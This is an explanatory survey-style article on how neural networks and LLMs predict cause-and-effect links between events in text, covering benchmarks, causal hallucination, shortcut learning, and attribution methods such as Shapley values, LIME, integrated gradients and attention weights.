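# Explaining neural networks' predictions of cause and effect: methods, faithfulness and user trust

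## What it means to explain a prediction that one event caused another

Neural networks are programs that learn from examples by adjusting a very large number of internal values. Researchers use them to read a text and predict whether one event in it caused another, usually with only a "yes" or "no" as the answer. These predictions are used in question-answering systems, event forecasts and databases that link events. *A Survey of Event Causality Identification* (Cheng, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists finance, law, healthcare and the military as fields that particularly need them.

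The reason for a network's answer is hard to find. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Deep Learning*, attribute this to such networks' excess of parameters and their "black-box nature". An observer can see the input text and the answer but can learn almost nothing from the numbers in between. Large language models (LLMs), the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from large amounts of text how to continue a text. They also follow written instructions, so anyone can ask one for its reason and get a fluent paragraph back. That paragraph may not report what produced the answer, and much of the research on explaining causal predictions examines whether it does.

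### The earthquake sentence

Caselli and Vossen (2017), in *The Event StoryLine Corpus*, published a benchmark, or shared test set, for detecting relations of time and cause between events. Its texts are news reports on 22 topics, including disasters, shootings and trials. One sentence describes an earthquake of at least magnitude 5.9 in a thinly populated part of southern Iran, "flattening seven villages and killing 10 people". Zhao and Yan (2026) use this sentence as an example in *Generating Effective CoT Traces for Mitigating Causal Hallucination* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning text a language model writes before its answer). The task is to decide whether one of the two events, "flattening" and "killing", caused the other.

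Most people would immediately say yes, although the causal link isn't in the sentence. Grammatically, the earthquake does both things. Readers infer the link by assuming that people were in the villages' houses and that the houses fell on them. Cheng and colleagues call this kind of link implicit. They contrast it with a report that a car bomb explosion in Algeria "resulted in" deaths and injuries, where the wording makes the link explicit.

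Event causality identification (ECI) is the task of deciding whether one event mentioned in a text caused another. In Cheng and colleagues' formal version, the network receives a text of *n* words and a set of events, each marked by the word that expresses it. It then labels any pair of events *cause*, *caused_by* or *none*. If the network decides that the flattening caused the killing, it labels the pair (flattening, killing) *cause* and the reversed pair *caused_by*. The two events may be in the same sentence, as in this example, or in different sentences of a longer document, which is harder.

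Much of the research tests only whether two events are causally linked, ignoring which one is the cause. For example, Zhao and Yan ask their models "Is there a causal relationship between" the two events, so a model that confused cause and effect could still answer "yes" and be marked correct. Cheng and colleagues used similar wording for some of the LLMs they tested. For others, they asked whether one event causes the other, repeated the question with the events swapped, and counted a link only if the two answers were logically consistent.

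What counts as a cause is looser than one might expect. Cheng and colleagues accept a causal link if any one of three conditions holds:

- the earlier event enables or prevents the later one;
- the later event would not have happened without the earlier one;
- the earlier event guarantees the later one.

The example of the Iranian villages clearly fails the last test, because a village can collapse without killing anyone if everybody is out in the fields. It probably passes the other two, though someone might have died in a landslide. EventStoryLine's relation is also loose, because it covers pairs in which one event explains or justifies the other.

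Even so, a "no" is defensible. Cheng and colleagues analyse a very similar sentence, about an earthquake that killed 14 people and left hundreds trapped in collapsed buildings. They draw arrows from the earthquake to the deaths and from the collapse to the trapping, but none from the collapse to the deaths. Someone who labelled the Iranian sentence the same way could treat the flattening and the killing as two effects of one earthquake. Zhao and Yan do not print the official label for their pair, but it would only be a yes or a no. They point out that existing ECI datasets contain binary labels and no reasoning steps, so a model can do well on them without producing a reason, and there is nothing in the data to compare a reason with.

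### Choosing a cause, and explaining one

Two related tasks are easy to mistake for ECI. One is a two-choice task that *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) calls causal judgment, in which the model picks the likelier cause or effect of an event from a list of candidates. For the earthquake, the model might be told that ten people died and asked whether this was because seven villages collapsed or because officials spoke to the press. This is much easier than the ECI question because one of the options has to be right, so the model never has to consider that there may be no link.

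The difference affects how good these models look. *Emerging Synergies in Causality and Deep Generative Models* (2023) reports that GPT-4 scored 98.1% on COPA, a well-known two-choice test. The survey also cites a finding that ChatGPT does well on pairs with a causal link and badly on pairs without one, which suggests that multiple-choice tests had overstated its ability. Task names are not always reliable either. The survey illustrates "event causality identification" with two sentences, about a car getting dirty and somebody washing it, and a question about which caused the other, which assumes that a causal link exists.

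In explanation generation, the model receives a cause and an effect and explains why one leads to the other. In an example from *Emerging Synergies*, an assailant strikes a man on the head and the man falls unconscious; the model explains that the blow disrupted his brain. The model can assume that the blow caused the fainting, so its skill at this task tells us little about its skill at ECI. Zhao and colleagues, reviewing early tests of the GPT models on all three tasks, note that the models identified causal links where there were none, yet wrote fairly complete and detailed explanations.

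### Two answers to "why?"

Suppose a network outputs "yes" for the Iranian villages and somebody asks why. They may want to know how flattened villages kill people. The answer is that walls and roofs come down and crush whoever is inside. This is a *mechanism explanation*, an account of why the cause leads to the effect in the world. Or they may want to know why the network output "yes", which a mechanism explanation doesn't answer. They then need a *model explanation*, an account of what in the input, or what inside the network, produced that output.

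An explanation of the event can be right while an explanation of the network's prediction is wrong, and vice versa. Suppose a network has learned to answer "yes" whenever a sentence contains an earthquake and a death. When a user asks for a reason, it writes that collapsing houses crushed the residents. This is very likely a true account of the earthquake, but it is a false account of the network, which would have answered "yes" even if every house had stayed standing. Such a case is plausible. Zhao and Yan found that Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, answered "yes" for 88.8% of the EventStoryLine pairs that have no causal link, an error researchers call causal hallucination. A "yes" from such a model about the earthquake would depend little on what happened in the villages.

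Conversely, a model explanation can be true without explaining the event. A network might answer "yes" by inferring that the collapse broke gas pipes and the gas poisoned people. A researcher who traced this inference correctly would have a true model explanation, even though nothing in the report supports that mechanism. More commonly, an analysis accurately shows that the word "killing" contributed most to the "yes", which doesn't explain how the ten people died.

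One way to distinguish the cause of the deaths from the cause of the network's prediction is to ask what would have happened if something had been different. An engineer or a rescue worker could judge whether the ten people would have lived if the houses had stayed up. A researcher can test whether the network would still output "yes" without the word "flattening" by editing the sentence and running the network again.

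Step-by-step reasoning in prose can make it hard to tell a mechanism explanation from a model explanation. In *Is ChatGPT a Good Causal Reasoner?*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT worked examples to imitate. One concerns whether an earthquake caused injuries, and it uses another news report of what appears to be the same earthquake. The example has six steps: an earthquake hit southern Iran; its magnitude was at least 5.9; that is enough to destroy buildings and make things fall; strong earthquakes typically cause casualties; the report mentions injured people; so the earthquake very probably caused the injuries. The middle steps are a rough mechanism explanation, but the whole list also looks like a model explanation because it comes before the answer and seems to lead to it. When ChatGPT writes a similar list about a new sentence, readers can't tell from the text whether the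 steps led it to its answer or whether it copied the pattern and added an answer it would have given anyway.

### Plausible, faithful, trusted, relied on

An explanation's *plausibility* is how convincing it seems to a reader, and its *faithfulness* is how accurately it describes what determined the model's output. In *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021) require an interpretable model's explanations both to make sense to the person making the decision and to represent the model's true reasons.

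The explanation about falling masonry is plausible to nearly everyone, but only an experiment on the network can show whether it is faithful. A faithful explanation can also be implausible. For example, "The network predicted a causal link because the sentence contains the word 'killing'" sounds silly, but users would benefit from knowing it if it is faithful.

Authors also use the word "faithful" for explanations that stick to the text. Zhao and Yan compare a small model's answers before and after extra training. In their example, a lawyer argued that an actress should be allowed to stay where she was until a judge approved her placement. Before the training, the model claimed that the argument caused the approval. Afterwards it answered "no" and explained that the approval was a separate, future event. Zhao and Yan call this explanation "more faithful", and it does fit the sentence better.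 In the stricter sense, though, a faithful explanation shows how the model arrived at its "no", and comparing the two answers cannot show that.

Trust and reliance concern the user. *Trust* is an attitude, which researchers can ask people about. *Reliance* is whether a user acts on the model's answer, whatever they say about trusting it. For example, an analyst compiling a record of how people die in earthquakes might get a "yes" for the Iranian pair. She might give the system the highest rating in a questionnaire but still look up every case herself, or complain about it but paste in its answers to meet a deadline.

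*False trust* is accepting a model's answer when it is wrong. A plausible explanation can lead to false trust. If the ten people had died in a landslide outside the villages, the paragraph about collapsing houses would read just as well, and the analyst would have no more reason to doubt it.

### The other "causal explanation"

In the literature, "causal explanation" often means using causal methods to explain a model of any kind, whether or not the model predicts causes. The survey by Chou and colleagues covers explanations in this sense. In one of their examples, a system refuses someone a loan, and the counterfactual explanation is that the applicant would have got the loan with an income above $15,000. The system predicts nothing about causes, and the only causal question is how the applicant's income affected the decision. The same is true of their medical example, in which networks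 reading X-ray images had learned to detect a metal token that the technicians used, and the token affected the predictions.

In ECI, the prediction is itself a claim about cause and effect, and it can be explained with or without a causal method. Explaining these predictions does sometimes overlap with causal methods of explanation. A researcher who deletes "flattening" from the earthquake sentence to see whether the model still answers "yes" is using a counterfactual method, and the result is a model explanation like any other. Chou and colleagues reviewed counterfactual algorithms that work on any model without access to its internals. They found that these algorithms are not based on a formal theory of causation and concluded that the explanations can lead readers to mistake correlations for causes.

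### Two claims about what explanations do

In their survey, Cheng and colleagues argue briefly for explainable ECI as a direction for future work. They want methods that set out the reasoning steps and evidence behind a causal conclusion. They write that black-box networks lack transparency and "reduce user trust", and that better explainability "will improve model reliability" and make the models more useful in real tasks.

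Supporting the claim about trust would require data from people, such as a comparison of two groups of users who see the same predictions, one with explanations and one without. Cheng and colleagues cite a literature review, Xu and Yang's *Interpretability research of deep learning* (2024). Its abstract begins by stating that the black-box nature of deep learning limits people's understanding of its decisions and their trust in them. It then lists what the review covers: families of interpretation algorithms, indicators for evaluating them, the relation between interpretability and performance, and applications. The abstract includes no user study or user data, and it discusses deep learning in general without mentioning causal predictions. One survey therefore takes the claim from another, which uses it as a starting point. The claim may still be true, but this citation is weak evidence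 for it.

To support the claim about reliability, Cheng and colleagues cite another general review of explainable AI, which presents explanation mainly as a way to improve trust. They do not define reliability. It could mean more correct answers overall, fewer false "yes" answers, or answers that stay the same when someone rewords the question or adds a misleading hint.

Whether an explanation improves accuracy also depends on when it is produced. An explanation produced after the answer cannot change that answer. It can help only indirectly, if someone reads it, spots a fault and repairs the network. Reasoning that a model writes before its answer, or that developers train it on, can change the answer directly, even if no user reads it. Any resulting gain in accuracy would therefore not be evidence that the reasoning is faithful. If explanations make users more willing to accept answers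 but don't improve accuracy, users will accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones.

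## How a network decides that one event caused another, and the shortcuts it takes

Before LLMs, researchers usually built an ECI system by taking a network already trained on a large amount of text and training it further on labelled event pairs. Mu and Li (2023), in *Enhancing Event Causality Identification with Counterfactual Reasoning*, describe a typical classifier of this kind, which uses BERT, a 2018 language network that converts each word of a text into a vector (a list of numbers).

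### From a sentence to a verdict

Given the sentence about the Iranian villages, the classifier would work as follows:

1. The dataset marks the two events, "flattening" and "killing", so the network doesn't have to find them.
2. BERT processes the whole sentence and outputs a vector of 768 numbers for each word. The vector for "killing" depends on the words around it, so it would be different in "killing time". BERT also outputs one vector for the sentence as a whole.
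3. The program joins the sentence vector *s* and the event vectors *a* and *b* end to end, which makes a list of 2,304 numbers.
4. It multiplies this list by a table of learned weights and squeezes each result into the range from −1 to 1: *h* = tanh(*W*₁[*s*; *a*; *b*]).
5. A second table of weights, *W*₂, converts *h* into two scores, one for "yes" and one for "no". A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If the scores are 2 for "yes" and −1 for "no", the probability of "yes" is e² / (e² + e⁻¹), or about 0.95, and the classifier outputs "yes".

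During training, the program compares this probability with a human annotator's label for the pair. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct label. In this example, the loss is about 0.05 if the label is "yes" and about 3 if it is "no". The program then adjusts BERT's internal values and both tables of weights to lower the loss, and repeats this over thousands of pairs.

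The loss depends only on the label and the probability, not on how the classifier reached that probability. A classifier that outputs 0.95 for every sentence with an earthquake and a death gets the same loss on the Iranian pair as one that outputs 0.95 because it relies on the houses having fallen, so training on this example does not favour the better classifier. More elaborate classifiers add background facts or link the events in a graph, but they still learn from yes/no labels.

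An LLM can do the task without this training. The user asks it the yes/no question, and it continues the text with an answer. In *SERE*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask for the answer in a fixed format so that a program can extract it. The prompt can also ask for several sentences of reasoning first, but the test scores only the verdict. With or without the reasoning, the LLM produces the verdict as it produces any other word, by computing a probability for each possible continuation.

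### Scores, and what inflates them

Accuracy is a misleading measure for ECI because most pairs of events in a text have no causal link. In Mu and Li's version of EventStoryLine, 1,770 of 7,805 pairs are causal. In Causal-TimeBank, another collection of annotated news reports, only 318 of 7,608 are. A program that always answered "no" would be right 77% of the time on EventStoryLine and 96% of the time on Causal-TimeBank. Researchers therefore report three other numbers:

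- precision, the share of "yes" answers that are correct;
- recall, the share of causal pairs that get a "yes";
- F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*) and is low if either of them is low.

Hao and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro on both datasets and on MAVEN-ERE, a much larger one built from Wikipedia articles. They compared a plain question, a prompt for step-by-step reasoning, and two more elaborate methods. Dr.ECI, which Cai and colleagues published in 2025, splits the question into several prompts. SERE, which Hao and colleagues propose, adds one causal and one non-causal solved example to the prompt, both similar in structure to the new case. Each cell gives F1, precision and recall, in that order, in percent.

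| Model and method | EventStoryLine | Causal-TimeBank | MAVEN-ERE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, plain question | 37.0 / 24.0 / 80.8 | 9.0 / 4.7 / 95.6 | 34.6 / 21.2 / 95.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, plain question | 42.3 / 28.4 / 82.9 | 10.1 / 5.4 / 80.5 | 36.9 / 23.1 / 91.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, reasoning first | 43.1 / 29.4 / 80.6 | 11.6 / 6.3 / 79.6 | 39.4 / 25.4 / 87.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Dr.ECI | 46.1 / 31.0 / 90.2 | 15.1 / 8.2 / 91.2 | 40.7 / 26.0 / 93.0 |
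| GPT-4o-mini, SERE | 49.9 / 48.3 / 51.5 | 20.0 / 13.8 / 36.3 | 42.3 / 34.5 / 54.6 |

When asked a plain question, both models find at least 80% of the causal links, but most of their "yes" answers are wrong. Based on Mu and Li's counts, a program that answers "yes" to every pair would get an F1 of 37.0 on EventStoryLine and 8.0 on Causal-TimeBank. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 37.0 and 9.0, so it seems to do little better than that program, though the comparison is rough because different papers prepare the pairs differently.

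Mu and Li's BERT classifier scored 50.9 on EventStoryLine and 50.1 on Causal-TimeBank, despite using a much older network. Its advantage over prompted LLMs probably comes from training on the labels, from which a classifier can learn how rarely the annotators marked a link. A prompted LLM lacks this information. Cheng and colleagues note that Causal-TimeBank concentrates on explicit causal links, so an LLM may also be marked wrong for correctly inferring an unstated one.

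The choice of non-causal pairs can matter more than the choice of model. Hao and colleagues also ran SERE on a version of Causal-TimeBank prepared for an earlier system, in which the non-causal pairs come from random pairing. Its F1 was 86.8, compared with a highest F1 of 22.7 on the original pairs, which it reached with four solved examples in the prompt instead of two. Randomly paired events usually have little to do with each other, so a model can reject them without considering causes. Hao and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small LLM, by training it further on labelled examples of this task. It scored 73.7 on EventStoryLine and 90.5 on Causal-TimeBank. They compared these scores with the earlier system's, so the scores probably aren't comparable with those in the table.

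Balancing the dataset also raises F1. *A Structured Clustering Approach for Inducing Media Narratives* (2026) reports a model's scores on equal numbers of causal and non-causal pairs. Its F1 was 70.3 on EventStoryLine and 67.1 on MAVEN-ERE, only slightly above the 66.7 it would get by always answering "yes". The model's precision of 55.3% and recall of 96.5% on EventStoryLine imply that it answered "yes" for about 78% of the non-causal pairs.

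The scores were published recently, but GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024 and are several generations old. We can't infer from these scores how the best models of late 2026 would do.

### Cue words and familiar pairs

Mu and Li identify two patterns that a classifier can learn instead of learning to judge causes. One is a cue word in the surrounding text, such as "generate", which often but not always signals a causal link. The other is a pair of events that is usually causal in the training data, such as an earthquake and a tsunami.

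Mu and Li give an example from the EventStoryLine dataset. A magnitude 6.1 earthquake hit the Indonesian province of Aceh, killing at least one person and "sparking panic in a region devastated by the quake-triggered tsunami of 2004". The BERT classifier had to decide whether "earthquake" and "tsunami" are causally linked. They aren't, because the tsunami happened years earlier and a different earthquake triggered it, but the classifier gave a causal link a probability of 97.9%. When Mu and Li plotted how much weight BERT gave each word, "earthquake", "spark", "quake" and "tsunami" stood out. "Sparking" does signal a causal link in this sentence, but the link is between the earthquake and the panic.

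To correct for both patterns, Mu and Li train the classifier to make two additional predictions. One uses the sentence with both events removed, and the other uses the two events without the sentence. They then subtract these predictions from the one for the full sentence:

*P*(full sentence) − α*P*(context only) − β*P*(events only)

The numbers α and β control how much to subtract, and the classifier outputs whichever label has the higher result. Suppose the probability of "yes" is 0.7 for the full sentence, 0.8 for the context and 0.9 for the event pair, and α and β are both 0.5. The result for "yes" is 0.7 − 0.4 − 0.45 = −0.15, and for "no" it is 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.15. The classifier outputs "no" because the full sentence supports "yes" less strongly than the fragments do.

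Subtracting a fragment's influence can penalise a sound inference, because fragments sometimes contain good evidence. In "the explosion caused the deaths", the word "caused" is enough to establish a causal link even if the events are missing. Mu and Li accept that their method is conservative and will discard some real causal links. In their tests, however, recall rose from 57.4% to 59.0% on EventStoryLine, and precision rose from 45.8% to 48.7%. F1 rose by 2.5 points there and by 3.4 points on Causal-TimeBank. These gains are modest, so either the two shortcuts account for only a small part of the classifier's errors or subtraction removes only a small part of their influence.

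A separate experiment gives stronger evidence that the classifier depends on familiar events. Mu and Li trained it on a third of the EventStoryLine documents and tested it on the rest. Its F1 was 73.3 when both events had appeared in the training data, 51.4 when one had, and 40.6 when neither had. Some of this drop may be because unusual events are harder to judge anyway. But the correction lowered the score on familiar pairs to 70.9 and raised it on unfamiliar ones to 44.4, as one would expect if the classifier had got some of the familiar pairs right from memory.

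LLMs can also remember event pairs from their general training, even without fine-tuning on ECI. *METER* (2026), a benchmark with several kinds of causal question about each passage, checks for this with a prompt that leaves out the passage and asks whether one named event caused another. It uses the answers to filter out pairs that the model may have memorised. Without the passage, an LLM could easily answer "yes" for an earthquake and a tsunami, but its answer couldn't depend on whether the earthquake in the passage was the one that caused the tsunami.

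### Related in meaning, but not as cause and effect

Two statements can be about the same subject without one explaining the other. In *CLEAR-3K*, Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar (2025) test whether language models can tell the difference. They collected 3,008 questions from textbooks, past exams and online teaching materials for grades 9 to 12. Each question pairs an assertion with a reason, and the model has to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the reason explains the assertion.

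In one biology question, the assertion is that the cerebellum coordinates movement and posture, and the reason given is that the medulla oblongata regulates coughing, sneezing and vomiting. Both statements are true and about the brain, but the second doesn't explain the first. The dataset has 718 pairs like this and 1,177 in which the reason does explain the assertion. In the other 1,113, one of the statements is false, so the answer is always "no".

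Liu and colleagues tested 21 models from five families, with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters (the internal values that a network learns). They summarise each model's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). If TP and TN are the numbers of correct "yes" and "no" answers, and FP and FN the numbers of wrong ones, then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TP + FP)(TN + FN))

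An MCC of 1 means every answer is right, and 0 means the answers are no better than chance. The table gives results for six of the models on the pairs where both statements are true.

| Model | Valid explanations accepted | Invalid explanations rejected | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2, 1B | 12% | 87% | −0.01 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 39% | 83% | 0.23 |
| Qwen3, 14B | 80% | 76% | 0.55 |
| LLaMA 3.3, 70B | 85% | 64% | 0.50 |
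| Qwen2.5, 72B | 87% | 66% | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 93% | 36% | 0.37 |

The smallest LLaMA model accepted 12% of the valid explanations and 13% of the invalid ones, so it was answering "no" most of the time. The 70B model was much better at recognising valid explanations but accepted over a third of the invalid ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that as models get larger, they go from rejecting too many explanations to accepting too many, and that the MCC levels off at about 0.55. The shift isn't uniform. Qwen3-14B is fairly balanced, and the smallest Gemma model, with 4 billion parameters, already accepts 90% of valid explanations and rejects only 36% of invalid ones. All 21 are open models from 2024 and 2025, so the plateau may not hold for newer systems.

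Liu and colleagues argue that the models use similarity of meaning as a substitute for causation. They measured how similar each reason was to its assertion. When the reason did not explain the assertion, the average similarity was 0.580 for the pairs that Qwen3-14B wrongly accepted and 0.547 for those it correctly rejected. When the reason did explain it, the averages were 0.593 for accepted pairs and 0.557 for rejected ones. The model therefore tended to answer "yes" when the two statements were more alike, whether or not the reason explained the assertion.

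These differences are less than half the typical spread of the scores within each group, so similarity alone can't explain the model's answers. The comparison also shows only a correlation. A more direct test would be to reword a reason so that it resembled the assertion less but still explained it, and check whether the model changed its answer.

CLEAR-3K may also be only partly about causes, since about a quarter of its questions are mathematical. In one, the assertion is that if two angles form a linear pair and one is 70°, the other is 110°, and the reason is that such angles always add up to 180°. The reason explains the assertion well, but it isn't a cause. The benchmark measures whether models can recognise explanations in general, so a model's score may not reflect how well it identifies the causes of events.

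Two experiments on event pairs by Hao and colleagues suggest that relatedness affects models' judgements about causes. In one, they gave GPT-4o-mini solved examples chosen because they shared words with the new case. On MAVEN-ERE, F1 was 33.4 with these examples, lower than with random examples (39.1) or none at all (36.9). On Causal-TimeBank, however, examples with shared words did better than random ones.

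In the other experiment, they added a path linking the two events, taken from ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts and how they are related. The path could include any relation, such as "is similar to" or "is an antonym of". Recall on EventStoryLine rose from 82.9% to 93.3%, while precision barely changed. These figures imply that GPT-4o-mini gave about a tenth more "yes" answers and that about two thirds of the extra answers were wrong. Showing the model that two events were connected in some way made it more likely to call them cause and effect.

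### Causal hallucination and causal neglect

High recall with low precision is the mark of causal hallucination, which Gao and colleagues had reported for ChatGPT in 2023. Zhao and Yan needed a way to measure it in order to study whether fine-tuning on reasoning text reduces it, so they introduced the *causal hallucination rate*:

causal hallucination rate = accuracy on causal pairs − accuracy on non-causal pairs

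A program that always answers "yes" gets 100% on causal pairs and 0% on non-causal pairs, so its rate is 100. One that always answers "no" has a rate of −100. A rate of zero isn't necessarily good, because a coin toss would also get zero. Zhao and Yan therefore report the rate together with the mean of the two accuracies.

Adding half the rate to the mean gives one accuracy, and subtracting it gives the other. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-1.5B had a mean accuracy of 52.97% on EventStoryLine and a rate of 83.54, half of which is 41.77. The model was therefore right on 94.7% of the causal pairs and only 11.2% of the non-causal ones. The same calculation gives the last two columns for the other models that Zhao and Yan tested.

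| Model | Mean accuracy | Hallucination rate | Right on causal pairs | Right on non-causal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 57.4% | 43.4 | 79% | 36% |
| GPT-4 | 51.4% | 53.3 | 78% | 25% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 59.0% | 60.6 | 89% | 29% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 58.8% | 60.3 | 89% | 29% |
| Llama3.2-1B | 55.6% | 76.4 | 94% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53.0% | 83.5 | 95% | 11% |

The two smallest models hallucinate the most, but their mean accuracy is no worse than GPT-4's. GPT-4 gave fewer wrong "yes" answers mainly because it gave fewer "yes" answers overall. None of these models reached a mean accuracy of 60%, and guessing would give 50%.

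Some answers counted as hallucinations reflect a disagreement about what "cause" means. Hao and colleagues give the example of a man who "was booked into county jail and later released on bail". A model they had prompted to reason before answering said "yes", on the grounds that nobody can be released on bail without being booked into jail. The label is "no", and Hao and colleagues treat the answer as a hallucination. But Cheng and colleagues count an event that enables a later one as a cause of it, and under that definition the model's answer is defensible.

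The opposite failure is *causal neglect*, in which a model answers that there isn't enough information to infer a causal link, although the text contains enough. The survey by Zhao and colleagues reports this for the Qwen family of models, citing *Mitigating Causal Bias in LLMs via Potential Outcomes Framework and Actual Causality* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which studied causal links in longer documents. The two Qwen models in the table answered "yes" for more than 70% of the non-causal pairs, so this can't be true of every Qwen model in every setting. The version of the model, the length of the text or the wording of the question may explain the difference.

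Zhao and colleagues suggest a possible cause for each failure. Hallucination may occur because models learn from text in which writers often state causal links, using phrases such as "lead to" and "therefore", but rarely mention that two events are unrelated. Neglect may come from the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions, which can make its answers more cautious.

The imbalance in texts can't fully explain the bias, because the same model can be biased in opposite directions on different tasks. Llama3.2-1B answered "yes" for 83% of the non-causal pairs in EventStoryLine, yet it rejected 88% of the valid explanations in CLEAR-3K. Qwen2.5-1.5B shows the same reversal, but milder. The two tests differ in subject matter, wording and answer format, and any of these could make a small model favour "yes" or "no" when it can barely judge the case.

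## Showing which words drove the prediction

A classifier that has learned to react to the word "because" can give the same answer as one that uses the whole sentence. *Attribution* is meant to tell them apart by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction. The highest-scoring words are then highlighted. Some methods get the scores by deleting words and running the network again, while others use calculations inside the network.

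### Scores from deleting words

The example below uses the sentence "Ten people died because seven villages were flattened" and invented probabilities. To keep the arithmetic short, it includes only two parts of the sentence, the cue word "because" and the event pair "died" and "flattened".

| Parts the network sees | Probability of "causal" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.30 |
| Cue word only | 0.70 |
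| Event pair only | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.95 |

Deleting the cue word from the full sentence lowers the probability by 0.45, and deleting the event pair lowers it by 0.25. These drops add up to 0.70, but the two parts together raise the probability by only 0.65. The sum is 0.05 too high because both drops include the same 0.05 effect, which appears only when both parts are present.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid the double counting. They add the parts one at a time, in every possible order, and average what each part contributes:

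- The cue word adds 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 if it comes first and 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45 if it comes second, so its value is 0.425.
- The event pair adds 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 if it comes first and 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25 if it comes second, so its value is 0.225.

The two values add up to exactly 0.65. For a set *N* of parts, the general formula for part *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (|*N*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*N*|!] × [*f*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *f*(*S*)]

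where *S* runs over all the sets of parts that leave out *i*, and *f*(*S*) is the network's output when it sees only the parts in *S*. If every word counts as a part, this eight-word sentence has 256 versions to test, and a 20-word sentence has more than a million. SHAP, the usual software for Shapley values, therefore relies on approximations. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes one that tests only a sample of the versions and another that passes scores backwards through the network.

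Shapley values do not explain the starting 0.30. This matters for causal predictions because many language models tend to answer "yes" regardless of the sentence. If a model gave 0.85 with neither part and 0.95 with both, the highlights would divide up only the last 0.10 and would not show the user the bias behind most of the answer.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, also works from altered copies of the input. It makes many copies of the sentence with random words missing, records the network's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results:

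probability ≈ *c* + *w*₁ × (cue word present) + *w*₂ × (event pair present)

The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ become the scores. If the four invented cases count equally in the fit, the weights are 0.425 and 0.225, the same as the Shapley values. With more parts, the two methods usually differ, partly because LIME gives more importance to copies that are close to the original. LIME's scores can also change from run to run because the copies are random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that users should not overlook this kind of uncertainty.

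### Scores from inside the network

Gradient methods leave every word in place and use calculus to find how fast the output would change if the numbers in a word's vector changed slightly. A large gradient means the output is sensitive to that word. But if a sentence contains two cue words and either would be enough for a "yes", a small change to one may have almost no effect, so both could get low scores.

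*Integrated gradients* address this by starting from a neutral baseline *x*⁰, such as a blank input, and moving in small steps to the real input *x*. The score for each number in a word's vector is

*aᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *xᵢ*⁰) × (average of ∂*F*/∂*xᵢ* along the path)

where *F* is the network's output, and the word's score is the sum over its vector. The scores of all the words add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*⁰), so they have the same bookkeeping property as Shapley values. The weakness is the path. Halfway between a blank and "killing" there is a list of numbers that corresponds to no word, and *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) describes a variant that takes a route through real words instead, at a much higher computing cost.

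*Attention weights* are the easiest scores to get, because the network computes them anyway. In a simple classifier with attention, the network turns each word into a vector *hₜ* and gives it a weight α*ₜ*, with the weights adding up to 1. It then makes its prediction from the weighted sum Σα*ₜhₜ*. A word with a weight of 0.6 makes up most of that sum, but this doesn't show that the network based its answer on that word, because *hₜ* also contains information from the neighbouring words. A large weight on "killing" may reflect something the network picked up from "because".

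### The dispute over attention

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights show which words drove a prediction. They trained recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, on tasks such as rating film reviews and answering questions about news stories. They argued that faithful weights should rank words much as other methods do, and that different weights should produce different predictions.

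Neither held reliably. Jain and Wallace compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 depending on the dataset. It was higher, between 0.48 and 0.84, for simple networks that process each word separately, which suggests that mixing neighbouring words lowers the agreement. They then searched for alternative weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative ones emphasised "was". The network's output was 0.01 both times, so it gave no reason to prefer the highlight on "waste", even though that highlight is the more plausible explanation.

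Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the comparison of rankings convincing but objected to the search for alternative attention weights. A network learns its attention weights together with its other parts, whereas Jain and Wallace had altered the weights in isolation, separately for each text, and had not produced a trained network that would produce the alternative weights itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers one possible explanation, not the only one, so a second set of weights does not discredit the first.

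They also ran their own tests. Forcing the attention weights to be equal barely hurt a classifier of news articles (its F1 fell from 96.4 to 96.0), so that dataset was no use for testing claims about attention. In another test, they gave the trained weights to a simpler network that processed each word separately. On hospital notes about diabetes, this network reached an F1 of 75.3 with the trained weights, 40.4 with equal weights, and 50.3 with alternative weights from a network they had trained to produce them. The alternative weights also did badly on film reviews, but they matched the trained weights on notes about anaemia.

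A second network can use the trained weights, so they are not arbitrary. This does not show that they are faithful, because a list of important words can help another network without recording how the first one reached its answer. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions using attention to get faithful word scores when gradient and deletion methods are designed to provide them. *Enjoy the Salience* (2021), however, reports that attention becomes more faithful when training steers it towards words that an independent measure marks as important. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) predicted that the debate would not end soon.

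For causal predictions, the sceptics seem to have the stronger argument. The networks in the 2019 experiments had one set of attention weights, but the standard small version of BERT has 144, so anyone plotting its attention has to choose among them or average them. Mu and Li's plot of attention to "quake" and "tsunami" suggests a shortcut, but their test on unfamiliar event pairs is much better evidence of one.

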